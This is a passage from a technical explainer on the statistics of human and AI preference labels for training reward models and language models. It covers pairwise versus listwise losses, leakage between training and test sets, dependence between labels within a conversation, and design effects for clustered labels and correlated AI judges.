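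Their remedy is to weight each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. Adding a near-copy then mainly reduces the weight of the response it resembles and has little effect on the other weights. In the Paris example, this kept the average utilities roughly the same with and without the copies. The method needs a good measure of similarity between responses, and Procaccia and colleagues do not claim to know how common harmful near-copies are in practice.

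A safer way to compare two groups is to have both judge some of the same responses, in sets of the same size and composition, and compare how often each response wins in each group. Differences in the candidates cannot explain a gap between the groups' win rates, and the comparison does not depend on the zero point or scale of either group's utilities.

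## How are reward models and language models trained on several responses per prompt?

Splitting full rankings into all their pairs is guaranteed to give consistent estimates for the best possible fit to the data. Developers of neural networks instead adjust the weights in small steps and stop early, so how they feed the pairs to the model also matters. OpenAI ran into this issue in 2022 while training InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

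### Why shuffled pairs made the reward model overfit

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which was faster than collecting comparisons one at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The researchers first shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, but the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting its training examples but predicting less well on new ones.

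The cause was repetition, since each response in a ranking of K responses belongs to K − 1 pairs. After shuffling, these pairs come up at different times, and each leads to a separate update of the model's weights. One pass over the pairs from a ranking of nine therefore trains the model on each response eight times. The labels also overlap. Once an update has raised the utility of response a because it beat b, the model can predict that a beats c just by recognising the text of a. Changing the learning rate of InstructGPT's reward model by up to 50% made little difference, but further passes over the data clearly worsened its predictions on held-out prompts.

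The fix was to process all the pairs from a prompt together:

1. The model reads each of the K responses once and outputs K utilities.
2. The training program computes the usual loss, −log σ(u_c − u_r), for every pair of a chosen and a rejected response.
3. It averages these losses over the prompt's pairs.
4. It averages the results over a batch of 64 prompts and updates the weights once.

The loss for one prompt is therefore

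loss = −(2 / (K(K − 1))) × Σ log σ(u_c − u_r)

where the sum runs over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Each response now contributes to one update per pass. Its pairs all act on the same version of the model, and together they reduce to a single number: the pairs it won, minus the pairs the model expected it to win, divided by the number of pairs. If four responses have equal utilities, the model expects each to win 1.5 pairs. The top response won three, so its number is (3 − 1.5)/6 = 0.25.

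The fix also saves computation. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so the model must process 72 responses if it handles each pair separately. It processes only nine if it handles all the pairs together, and comparing the responses' utilities takes almost no extra computation.

Ouyang and colleagues report much better accuracy on held-out data but give no figures. Averaging within a prompt both removes the repetition and reduces the weight of long rankings, so their result shows that the combination works but not how much each change contributes.

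The labelling instructions encouraged ties, and the researchers dropped the tied pairs, so the guarantee for full rankings does not strictly apply to this dataset.

### How much should a long ranking count?

Summing the loss over pairs gives a ranking of nine responses six times the weight of a ranking of four, because it contains 36 pairs rather than 6. Averaging the loss within each prompt gives the two rankings equal weight. The developer can also weight each ranking by its information. By the earlier count for evenly matched responses, a ranking of nine is worth 10.8 comparisons and a ranking of four is worth 3.6, so the ranking of nine should count three times as much. Giving each pair a weight of 3/(K + 1), where K is the number of responses in the ranking, achieves this.

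| Weighting | Weight of one pair, K = 4 | Weight of one pair, K = 9 | Ranking of nine relative to ranking of four | Information used in an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By pair | 1 | 1 | 6 | 94% |
| By prompt | 1/6 | 1/36 | 1 | 75% |
| By information | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3 | 100% |

The last column assumes that half the rankings have four responses and half have nine, and that all of them measure the same quantity, such as the effect of one feature on utility. If a ranking has n pairs and each has weight w, the precision of the estimate is proportional to

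(Σ w n)² / Σ (w² n (K + 1)/3)

with both sums running over the rankings. Weighting by prompt wastes a quarter of the information because it treats a ranking of nine as no better than a ranking of four.

Equal weight per prompt may still be the better choice for a reward model. The information count assumes that the noise in each response is independent. If a labeller misreads the prompt, the mistake affects the whole ranking, and the extra pairs add much less information than the formula implies. Long rankings may also be more common for some kinds of prompt, which would then dominate training. With enough data, all three weightings lead to the same utilities if the Plackett–Luce model holds and the length of a ranking does not depend on its outcome. If the model is wrong, the weighting affects which prompts it fits best. Lambert's textbook also describes balancing the comparisons from each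 prompt.

### Training the language model directly

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, gives two ways to learn from rankings: splitting them into pairs, or replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with the Plackett–Luce one. Developers can do either with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the language model's own probabilities supply the utility of a response y to a prompt x:

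h(y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and β is a setting that controls how far the two may drift apart. A response has a high h if training has made it more likely. For one pair, the loss is

−log σ(h(y_c) − h(y_r))

and for a ranking y_1, …, y_K, from best to worst, it is

−Σ [ h(y_t) − log(e^(h(y_t)) + … + e^(h(y_K))) ], for t = 1 to K − 1

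The second formula is the negative logarithm of the Plackett–Luce probability, with h in place of u. Strictly, a response's utility equals h plus a term that depends only on the prompt, but this term is the same for every candidate and cancels in both formulas.

Earlier methods also trained on whole lists of responses. Song and colleagues' PRO (2024) used a Plackett–Luce loss, and Liu and colleagues' LiPO (2025) used losses from learning to rank, the field concerned with training search engines to order their results.

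The losses differ in how strongly they raise or lower the probability of each response. At the start of training, π and π_ref are the same model, so every h is zero. The table shows the slope of each loss at that point for a ranking of four responses. A positive number means the first update tends to make the response more likely.

| Loss | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
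| All six pairs, averaged | +0.25 | +0.08 | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| Winner only | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Full ranking, Plackett–Luce | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |

The all-pairs loss is symmetric, raising the best response as much as it lowers the worst. The Plackett–Luce loss lowers the worst response more than it raises the best, because the worst response is passed over at all three stages of the ranking. The overall size of these changes matters less, since developers can offset it with the learning rate.

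### Does a listwise loss beat splitting into pairs?

A fair test would use the same rankings and amount of computation for both methods, and change only the loss. Based on the earlier count, the direct fit should have only a small advantage for rankings of five responses, equivalent to about 9% more data.

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs come close to this test in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, though with simulated robot arms. The AI model GPT-5.6 Luna ranked sets of three, four or five images by how far a task had progressed. The researchers trained reward models either on the full rankings, using Plackett–Luce, or on all the pairs within them, with the same number of ranking queries. Over three tasks and three ranking lengths, the robots succeeded 52% of the time on average with Plackett–Luce and 54% with pairs. The largest gap in favour of Plackett–Luce was 26% against 7%, for pressing a button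 with rankings of five, but it was not significant after correction for the nine comparisons. With only five runs per setting, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, ran a closely matched comparison of training language models on full rankings and on pairs. Five model configurations each answered 4,000 prompts, and a reward model ranked the answers. The researchers kept the 1,675 rankings that had a clear gap between neighbouring places, then used DPO to train Qwen models of three sizes on either full rankings or pairs. Both methods had the same number of updates. Each update used either 16 rankings or 160 pairs, because 16 rankings of five answers contain 160 pairs.

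Spearman correlation measured how well the trained model's probabilities ordered five answers to new prompts, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Using the full rankings raised the correlation from 0.100 to 0.113 for the smallest model, from 0.042 to 0.047 for the middle model and from 0.448 to 0.453 for the largest. The differences for the smallest and largest models exceed the variation between runs, but all three are small, as expected from theory.

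Haldar and colleagues' own losses did better, with one version reaching 0.149, 0.129 and 0.486. These losses compare each response, as a good example, with the responses ranked below it, as bad examples. Training then separates the two groups according to an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are.

The loss is algebraically equal to a weighted sum over all pairs, although the paper presents the method as an alternative to splitting the ranking into pairs. With five responses, the pair ranked i and j has weight (j − i) / (5(6 − i)), so the weight is 0.16 for first against last and 0.04 for first against second. The improvement therefore comes from a different pairwise loss with different weights, not from avoiding the split into pairs. The paper's theorem guarantees that the fitted utilities preserve the order of the responses, but not the odds between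 them.

### A large gain that mostly came from somewhere else

*Beyond Pairwise*, by Tang and Feng, reports much larger gains. They generated five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways. One used the Plackett–Luce loss on the top two places, and another used a Mallows model, in which the chance of picking a response depends only on its place in an underlying order. For example, the chances for four responses, from first place to last, might be 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, regardless of how much the responses differ in quality.

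AI judges compared the trained models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 1.5 |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% | 11.5 |
| Plackett–Luce, top two | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% | 3.5 |
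| Mallows, best against worst | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% | 1.5 |
| Mallows, top two | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% | 3.5 |

Splitting the rankings into pairs did worst here, although it used the same labels as the Plackett–Luce method and took three times as long to train. Ranking the top two of five responses gives seven pairs, and training took nearly eight times as long as with one pair, which suggests that the researchers treated the pairs as separate examples. If so, the best response went through four updates per pass, the same repetition that made InstructGPT's reward model overfit. The experiment shows that this way of using pairs works badly, but it does not compare a listwise loss with pairs processed together.

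The table also shows that most of the Mallows gain comes from changing the loss rather than from using rankings. Changing the loss while still training on a single pair per prompt raised the raw AlpacaEval score from 40.2% to 48.7%, which is two thirds of the total improvement, and the share was even larger on Arena-Hard. The Mallows loss for a pair has an upper limit, whereas DPO's grows without limit as the model's prediction moves further from the label. A mislabelled pair therefore does less damage under the Mallows loss, which may explain part of the gain. Answer length probably explains some of it too, because the length-adjusted scores barely moved.

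The advantage of rankings over ordinary DPO for this model disappeared when Tang and Feng replaced the Arena-Hard judge, GPT-4.1 mini, with GPT-5 mini. DPO scored 25.9%, Plackett–Luce 24.9% and Mallows with the top two places 25.8%. Longer rankings made little difference. With the original judge, Mallows scored 37.2% on Arena-Hard with the top two places and 37.4% with the top four, which gives the complete order of five responses.

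### When the rankings contain errors

Rankings might help more when some labels are wrong. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, propose a loss for this situation:

(1 − ρ) × (loss on the observed ranking) + ρ × (loss on the worst-case ranking)

Both losses are Plackett–Luce losses, and ρ is a small number such as 0.05. The worst-case ranking is the one with the lowest probability under the current model. It is provably always the model's own order reversed, so a program can find it by sorting instead of trying every possible order. The second term penalises large gaps between utilities, which limits how much the model can learn from any one ranking.

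They trained Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt, and measured agreement with held-out rankings by Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. With clean labels, pairwise DPO scored slightly higher than Plackett–Luce on the 0.6-billion-parameter model (0.298 against 0.288) but lower on the 8-billion-parameter model (0.316 against 0.362). They then corrupted every training ranking by moving a lower response into first place. On the larger model, DPO fell to 0.04, Plackett–Luce to 0.10 and the robust version to 0.15.

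The pairwise baseline used chosen–rejected comparisons, so it probably used less of each ranking than the other methods. Moving the wrong response to the top corrupts a best-against-worst pair but leaves the other three responses in the same order. Splitting the ranking into all its pairs would also preserve that order, so the experiment supports keeping more of the ranking but does not show that a listwise loss is necessary.

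Wu and colleagues also trained models on the models' own responses, which a reward model ranked during training. Without the robust term, going from two responses per prompt to four gave no consistent benefit. For the 8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen answer 25.0% of the time with two responses and 23.8% with four. With the robust term (ρ = 0.05), the figures were 27.7% and 28.9%. Two responses therefore gave most of the improvement over ordinary pairwise training, and using four requires twice as much generation.

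### Reading the prompt only once

Splitting a ranking into pairs need not be slow. If the model processes each response only once, as in InstructGPT, the all-pairs and Plackett–Luce losses take almost the same time to compute. But the model still processes the prompt once for every response, and in a conversation the prompt includes the whole history, which may be much longer than the responses.

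*Preference Packing* (Cho, 2026) removes this repetition by putting the prompt and all its responses in one sequence. A mask prevents each response from drawing on the others, and each response's position numbers continue from the end of the prompt, so the model processes every response as if it directly followed the prompt. The probabilities are the same as they would be without packing, so the method saves time without changing what the model learns.

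If the prompt has length P, the responses have lengths R_1 to R_K and the longest has length R_max, Cho estimates the cost of attention (the step that relates each word to earlier ones) relative to ordinary processing as

(P + R_1 + … + R_K)² / (K × (P + R_max)²)

With a prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and four responses of 100 tokens each, the ratio is 0.40. With a prompt of 200 tokens and four responses of 500 tokens each, it is 2.5, so packing would take more computation. Packing is therefore useful for late turns in a long conversation but a poor fit for reasoning models, whose responses can be very long.

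In tests on three datasets, packing cut training time by 20% to 22% at the same batch size and peak memory by 20% to 36%. These datasets contained only pairs, so the savings for longer rankings are estimates from the formula. On a 72-billion-parameter model, packing made training 1.53 times as fast, sorting examples by length made it 2.62 times as fast, and combining the two made it 3.22 times as fast.

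### Keeping related labels on the same side of the split

Developers hold back part of their data to test a model on examples it has not seen. If they assign individual pairs to the training and test sets at random, the same response can appear in both sets. For example, if 80% of the pairs from rankings of four go into training, then in about 92% of the test pairs, both responses will also appear in training pairs.

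This leakage alone can produce a good score, even for a model that memorises its training pairs and learns nothing about quality. If five of the six pairs from a ranking of four responses are in the training set, the model can infer the sixth whenever another response ranks between the two in that pair. This is true of half the pairs, and guessing on the rest gives an accuracy of 75%. For a ranking of K responses, the accuracy is 1 − 1/K, or 89% for nine responses. By comparison, InstructGPT's reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the preferences of the labellers whose data they were trained on.

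Choices of a single winner leak even more, because every pair from such a choice contains the winner. One training pair therefore reveals the answer to all the others, and the memorising model scores 100%.

Leakage also hides overfitting. OpenAI could detect that training on shuffled pairs caused overfitting because its validation prompts came from different customers than its training prompts. If the researchers had split the pairs at random between training and validation, memorisation would have raised the validation score.

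Multi-turn conversations can also leak test data into training. In HH-RLHF, the history at the third turn includes the winning response from the second. If the third turn is in the training set and the second is in the test set, the model has seen the winning response in training but perhaps not the losing one. A model that scores familiar text more highly would then look more accurate than it is.

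The remedy is to keep all pairs from a prompt, all turns of a conversation and all branches of an OpenAssistant tree on the same side of the train-test split. In Community Alignment, where many people judged the same opening candidates, conversations that share those candidates also belong together. Haldar and colleagues avoided the problem by dividing their prompts into training, validation and test sets before generating any responses. Ouyang and colleagues split by the customer who wrote the prompt, after removing prompts that shared a long opening passage. A developer can measure the leak by training the same reward model twice, once with pairs assigned at random and once with groups kept whole, and comparing the test scores.

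Splitting the data by customer still leaves the same labellers in both the training and test sets. Ouyang and colleagues therefore divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of familiar labellers with 72.4% accuracy and those of new labellers with 69.6%, so testing on familiar labellers overstated accuracy on new people by about three percentage points. OpenAI had screened its labellers and trained them on the same instructions, so the gap could be larger in a dataset whose annotators disagree more. Developers who want to predict the preferences of the general public should therefore hold out annotators as well as prompts and conversations.

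## Why are labels from the same conversation dependent, and when does it matter?

Labels from one conversation are nearly always dependent, because the same person usually gives them and each turn builds on earlier ones. If the statistical model accounts for this dependence, the analyst doesn't need to correct for it. If the model omits some of it, the error bars may be too narrow, and in some cases the estimate itself is wrong.

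### Where the dependence comes from

Take again the woman who asks whether to lend her brother money. Her labels can be related for several reasons:

- She has lasting tastes. If she likes blunt advice, she will tend to pick the blunter reply at every turn, and in her other conversations too.
- Her turns share a history. Once she has said that he never repaid the last loan, a reply that overlooks this will probably lose at the second turn and again at the third.
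- The reply she chooses becomes part of the next context. If she picks one that proposes a written contract, later candidates will build on the contract, and nobody learns what she would have chosen if the conversation had gone the other way.
- Her next message reacts to that reply. If she writes that a contract would insult him, tactful replies gain an advantage at the next turn.
- The protocol may fix the model. In PRISM, the model she rates highest at the opening writes both candidates from then on. If that model is wordy, all the later candidates will be wordy.

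Taste links all of an annotator's labels, including those from different conversations. The other connections end with the conversation.

Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured how strongly labels persist in 202 conversations between four German speakers and several chatbots. An AI judge labelled each reply for three properties, including whether it was manipulative. In the median conversation, the correlation between a label and the next one was 0.35, 0.31 and 0.16 for the three properties. Differences between conversations accounted for about 40% of the variation in the manipulation label, whereas a turn-to-turn correlation of 0.35 would by itself make that share only 3.5%. An analyst who looks only at neighbouring turns can therefore miss much of the dependence.

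These are not preference labels, and one person supplied 79% of the turns. The judge also received the labels of the five preceding turns, which may explain some of the persistence. Preference labels from an AI judge could become dependent in the same way if the judge's input includes its earlier choices.

### When dependence is harmless

An analyst can multiply probabilities without assuming independence, provided that each one is conditional on everything before it. This is the chain rule of probability. For labels y_1 to y_T, the contribution to the probability of the conversation is

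P(y_1 | h_1, a) × P(y_2 | h_2, a) × … × P(y_T | h_T, a)

Here a is the annotator, and h_t is everything in the conversation up to the label at turn t, including the current candidates and the earlier labels. An analyst can leave out the factors for the user's messages and the candidates. If the messages reveal something about the annotator's tastes, leaving out their factors loses that information but doesn't bias the fit.

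The logarithm of this product is a sum over turns, the same sum a program computes when it treats each turn as a separate example. So the usual fit is valid if the model correctly describes how each label depends on the history and the annotator.

The usual standard errors are also valid. They depend on the prediction errors, which are the differences between each label (1 or 0) and its predicted probability. Suppose the model predicts 0.7 at the third turn, using everything that happened at the first two. If 0.7 is correct, the prediction error averages zero whatever the earlier errors were. Errors from different turns are therefore uncorrelated even though the labels are correlated. Statisticians model other sequences of categories this way too. *A comparison of statistical models for short categorical or ordinal time series*, for example, describes regressions that use past outcomes to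 predict the next one.

The argument also applies to PRISM's rule for choosing the language model. The rule uses only recorded ratings, with ties broken at random, so a statistical model that conditions on the history already accounts for it.

A reward model that takes the whole conversation as input meets part of the condition. That input includes the fact that the brother never repaid the loan, but it doesn't normally include who is judging.

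### What breaks the argument

Labels from the same conversation can be dependent when a model leaves out the conversation history. Analysts who describe preferences by features such as length often look only at the two responses. If a user asks for shorter answers at the second turn, she will probably favour short ones at the second and third turns, and a model that omits her request will be wrong in the same direction both times.

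Leaving out annotators' lasting tastes has a similar effect. Suppose each turn offers a list and a paragraph. Half of the annotators pick the list with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and nothing in the conversation changes this. Overall, annotators pick the list half the time. The probability of two list choices in a row is 0.8² = 0.64 in one group and 0.2² = 0.04 in the other, or 0.34 on average. After one list choice, the probability of another is therefore 0.34/0.5 = 0.68, up from 0.5. The covariance of the two labels is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 and each has a variance of 0.25, so their correlation is 0.36.

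Here, choosing the list the first time is evidence, at odds of 4:1, that the annotator belongs to the group that likes lists, but it doesn't influence the second choice. Within each group, the two choices are uncorrelated. If the analyst doesn't know which group each annotator belongs to, the estimated share of list choices still approaches 50%, but the usual standard error is too small unless the analyst clusters the labels by annotator.

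How much this matters depends on which effect is being estimated. If the list appears on the left or the right at random, annotators in both groups pick the left-hand response half the time, whatever they picked before. Their choices have a correlation of 0.36 when coded as "list" or "paragraph" but zero when coded as "left" or "right", so the taste for lists adds uncertainty to the estimate for lists but not to the estimate for position. It affects an estimate for length only if lists tend to be longer or shorter than paragraphs. For example, if the list is the longer response 80% of the time, one group picks the longer response 68% of the time and the other 32%, which gives a correlation of 0.13.

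Grouping labels by conversation can still be necessary when placement is random, but the problem can be easy to miss. In simulations, Schessl tested for an association between a feature and a label across turns when none existed. The ordinary test gave about the intended rate of false positives if either the feature or the label did not persist from turn to turn, but a rate of up to 71% if both did. This result doesn't cover the list example, because the simulations contain no lasting differences between conversations. In that example, whether the annotator picks the list persists from turn to turn, even though the side with the list and the side she picks do not.

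A later turn may also exist only because of an earlier choice. Suppose the conversation continues only if the annotator picks the list. Out of 100 annotators, 50 pick it and go on to a second turn. Of these, 40 like lists and pick the list 80% of the time, while 10 don't and pick it 20% of the time, which gives 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 list choices. Pooling the turns gives 84 list choices out of 150, or 56%, although the true share is 50%. Larger standard errors do not fix this, because the estimate itself is wrong. Including in the model whether each annotator likes lists corrects the estimate.

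Real people's tastes do seem to last. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues showed participants the instructions for an ideal assistant that they had written two years earlier, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, though 47% edited them. Yet tuning a model to each participant's own ratings added little. At the opening turn, participants chose the personalised model's reply 31.8% of the time, compared with 28.5% for a model tuned on everyone's ratings. The difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. People's tastes may differ less than in the list example, or the roughly 46 ratings that the average PRISM participant gave may be too few to learn them from.

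### Lasting taste or the effect of an earlier choice?

When list choices tend to follow list choices, one possible explanation is that choosing one list makes people want another. Economists face the same question about employment, since people who worked last year are more likely to work this year. Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) explains the possibilities with urns of red and black balls. Each person draws from their own urn in every period, and a red ball means the event being studied happens.

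| Urns | Equivalent for preference labels | What earlier choices reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, with fixed contents | Everyone is equally likely to pick the list | Nothing |
| Different for each person, with fixed contents | Lasting tastes | The person's taste, however long ago the choice was |
| Identical at first, with red balls added after each red draw | Choosing a list makes people want another | How far their preferences have changed |
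| Identical at first, with some balls replaced at random after each draw | Moods or interests that drift | The person's recent state, with old choices revealing less |

These can be very hard to tell apart. If drawing a black ball also adds black balls, the changing urns give every sequence of draws exactly the same probability as fixed urns whose contents vary from urn to urn in a suitable way. We therefore could not distinguish the two from a single conversation per person, however many people took part.

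Heckman's remedy is to follow people over time and regress their outcomes on their earlier ones, with a separate baseline for each person. Without separate baselines, differences between people look like effects of the past. In the list example, the estimated odds of picking a list would be 4.5 times as high after a list choice as after a paragraph choice, although the earlier choice has no effect. In data on married women past their childbearing years, Heckman found that past employment did affect current employment, but that methods that controlled poorly for differences between the women greatly overstated the effect.

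Estimating a separate baseline for each person works badly when each person gives only a few labels. If someone picks the list half the time, independently at each of three turns, six of the eight possible sequences include a list choice before the last turn. The share of those choices followed immediately by another list choice averages 42% across the six sequences, rather than 50%, which wrongly suggests that choosing a list makes people less likely to choose one at the next turn.

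Datasets that identify annotators across conversations, such as PRISM and Community Alignment, allow a better comparison. An annotator's opening choice can't be a reaction to an earlier turn, so if their opening choices are correlated across conversations, that mainly reflects taste. If labels within a conversation are more strongly correlated, the difference probably comes from the shared history or the earlier choices. The analyst would still need to compare similar kinds of candidates, which isn't possible with PRISM's later turns.

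### When a later turn measures something else

Labels from different turns may measure different things, whether or not they are dependent. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that most participants' scores in the opening turn centred near 50 on the 100-point scale and covered more than 50 points. In later turns, the average score was higher, and the scores within a turn fell in a narrow band towards the top of the scale. They say both changes are to be expected, because participants are by then rating two similar samples from their favourite model.

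Part of the narrowing comes from having fewer responses. If scores are normally distributed, going from four responses to two cuts the expected range by 45%, even when the responses are no more alike.

The rise in the average is more informative, because if the opening ratings were pure noise, the winning model would score no better than average at the next turn. Its higher scores suggest that the opening rating reflects something lasting about the model or the participant's opinion of it. Participants may also rate more generously once they have settled on a model.

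A regression that pools all the turns therefore mixes differences between models with smaller differences between samples from one model. Zhang and colleagues used only PRISM's opening turns in their training experiments, which compared candidates drawn from 21 models with candidates drawn from one. Their reason was that PRISM switches to a single model after the opening turn, which would have blurred the comparison. The restriction keeps 29% of PRISM's choice events (8,011 of 27,172) but about 71% of the pairs that PRISM could supply.

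Kirk and colleagues faced a related problem in PRISM-X when they asked whether people prefer longer replies. Over a whole conversation, longer replies may lead people to prefer a model, but people may also talk more to a model they already like, which makes its transcript longer. They therefore looked at the opening replies, which the models wrote before the conversations diverged. Each additional 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57.

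### Compar:IA votes by conversation depth

In their study of the French arena Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues avoid dependence within conversations by keeping only the last vote in each that names a winner. This discards ties, turns without a vote and any earlier decisive votes. These exclusions and the restriction to French reduce about 208,000 reactions to 137,293 votes. Few conversations had more than one decisive vote, so dropping the earlier ones loses little information about which responses win. But the remaining votes can't show how one person's judgement changes during a conversation. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a separate dataset of reactions to individual messages, which would suit that question better.

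The votes may still be dependent because one person can hold many conversations, and the release doesn't identify users. Zilinskas and colleagues report intervals calculated as if every vote were independent.

They then compared votes cast after one turn with the 11% cast after two or more. In a model that includes only formatting, a response with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 30.1% higher odds of winning after one turn, but only 7.4% higher after two or more. The table gives results from a fuller model that also adjusts for length and language. Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words in a moving window of 50 words.

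| Feature | Change in odds after one turn | After two or more turns | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +15.8% | +3.1% | Yes |
| Headings | +8.6% | +3.5% | Yes |
| Length | +10.9% | +7.7% | No |
| Vocabulary variety | +16.2% | +13.7% | No |

Each conversation contributes one vote, so dependence between turns cannot explain these differences. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text and headings help voters find the important parts of an answer when they have little else to judge it by. After several turns, voters have also seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections, so formatting may affect their votes less.

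Another explanation is that users decide whether to continue, and those who do may have different tasks or tastes from those who stop. Letting the effect of formatting vary by subject left the contrast almost unchanged, so subject matter probably isn't the reason. But this check doesn't cover other differences in users' tasks or tastes.

The way the study measures formatting may also contribute, because the formatting features appear to be counts over everything a model has written before the vote. After three turns, ten extra bold phrases are spread over three replies and may be less noticeable than in a single reply. Vocabulary variety is an average, so it would not have this problem. This explanation fits the results for bold text and headings. However, it can be only part of the explanation, because length is also a running total and its association fell much less, and in the formatting-only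 model the association with emoji rose from 2.4% to 6.0%.

Zilinskas and colleagues propose an experiment that adds or removes formatting at random while keeping the content fixed. If their theory is right, this should change votes more after one turn than after several. Users would still choose how long to continue, though, so the experiment would also need to randomise when each user votes.

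## How are uncertainty and sample size computed when labels come in groups?

A cluster is a group of labels that share a source of variation, such as a conversation, an annotator or a prompt. Labels in a cluster partly repeat each other, so a thousand labels from ten people usually provide less information than a thousand labels from a thousand people. A short formula roughly estimates how much less. Analysts can then calculate the error bars in several ways, each with its own assumptions.

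### The design effect

Suppose a cluster has m labels, each with variance v, and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their total is

m × v × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Independent labels would give m × v. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. The effective sample size is the number of labels divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent labels that would give the same precision.

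In the earlier example of annotators who like lists or paragraphs, two labels from the same conversation had a correlation of 0.36. With three turns per conversation, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.72, so 300 labels from 100 conversations are equivalent to about 174 independent labels. The true standard error is √1.72 ≈ 1.31 times the one computed by assuming that all 300 labels are independent.

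When clusters are large, even a much smaller correlation can reduce the effective sample size by a larger factor. Community Alignment has 233,319 choices from 3,603 annotators, or about 65 each. The table shows its effective sample size under different assumed values of the correlation between one annotator's choices.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective number of choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 142,000 |
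| 0.05 | 4.2 | 56,000 |
| 0.20 | 13.8 | 17,000 |

However many labels one annotator gives, they carry no more information than 1/ρ independent labels. At ρ = 0.05 the limit is 20 per annotator, so the 169,352 comparisons in HH-RLHF, which came from about 143 workers, would be equivalent to at most about 2,860 independent labels. Community Alignment seemed to hold about twice as much information as HH-RLHF when we counted only the dependence within each choice. If ρ is 0.05 in both datasets, it holds about 30 times as much, mainly because it has 25 times as many annotators.

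Uneven clusters reduce the effective sample size further. The formula then uses the average cluster size weighted by labels, which is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of labels. At one point, about 20 of HH-RLHF's workers had supplied about 80% of the data. If that held for the whole dataset, with labels split equally among those 20 workers and equally among the rest, this average would be about 5,500, and the effective sample size would fall to about 620. Giving each worker roughly equal weight would bring it back to about 2,700, but the estimate would then describe the average worker rather than the average label.

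### Planning a study

A designer can use the same formula to work out how many people to recruit. To estimate a win rate near 50% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a study needs about 1,067 independent labels. If ρ is 0.05 and each annotator gives 10 labels, the design effect is 1.45, so the study needs about 1,550 labels from 155 people. If each annotator gives 65 labels, the study needs about 4,480 labels from 69 people. With fewer than 54 people, the study cannot reach this precision, however many labels each person gives.

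The best number of labels per annotator depends on the cost of recruiting. If recruiting one annotator costs as much as c labels, the cheapest design collects about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ) labels from each. When c = 10 and ρ = 0.05, this is about 14.

### Nine AI judges worth two

The design effect also applies when several judges assess the same item. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes on an item were worth

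9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. On RewardBench, a test of pairwise preferences, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine votes were worth 1.99. At a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

Item difficulty explains little of the correlation between judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed about equally, the average correlation fell to 0.06. Using only the best judge from each family didn't help either, since the seven remaining judges were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes. The majority vote of all nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On a second dataset, the majority vote did clearly worse than the best judge (77.7% against 84.2%).

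Human annotators were less alike. By the same measure, ten human labels on one item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent labels, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. These figures describe different people judging the same item. The Community Alignment calculation needs the correlation between one person's labels on different items, which could be higher or lower.

### Which correlation to use

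Datasets usually store labels as "left won" or "right won". Labels coded this way can't be used to estimate ρ because, as the list example showed, random placement removes the correlation from them.

The relevant correlation is between the labels' contributions to the coefficient being estimated. In a Bradley–Terry regression, label t contributes

x_t × (y_t − p_t)

Here x_t is the difference in the feature between the left and right responses, y_t is 1 if the left one won and 0 otherwise, and p_t is the predicted probability that the left one wins. If x_t is +1 when the list is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, and p_t is 0.5, then choosing the list contributes +0.5 whichever side it is on, and choosing the paragraph contributes −0.5. These contributions have the correlation of 0.36 that does not appear in the stored labels.

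The previous section gave the corresponding correlations for length (when the list is the longer response 80% of the time) and for position, so one dataset of 300 labels has at least three effective sample sizes.

| Effect being estimated | Correlation of contributions | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| List or paragraph | 0.36 | 1.72 | 174 |
| Longer or shorter | 0.13 | 1.26 | 238 |
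| Left or right | 0 | 1 | 300 |

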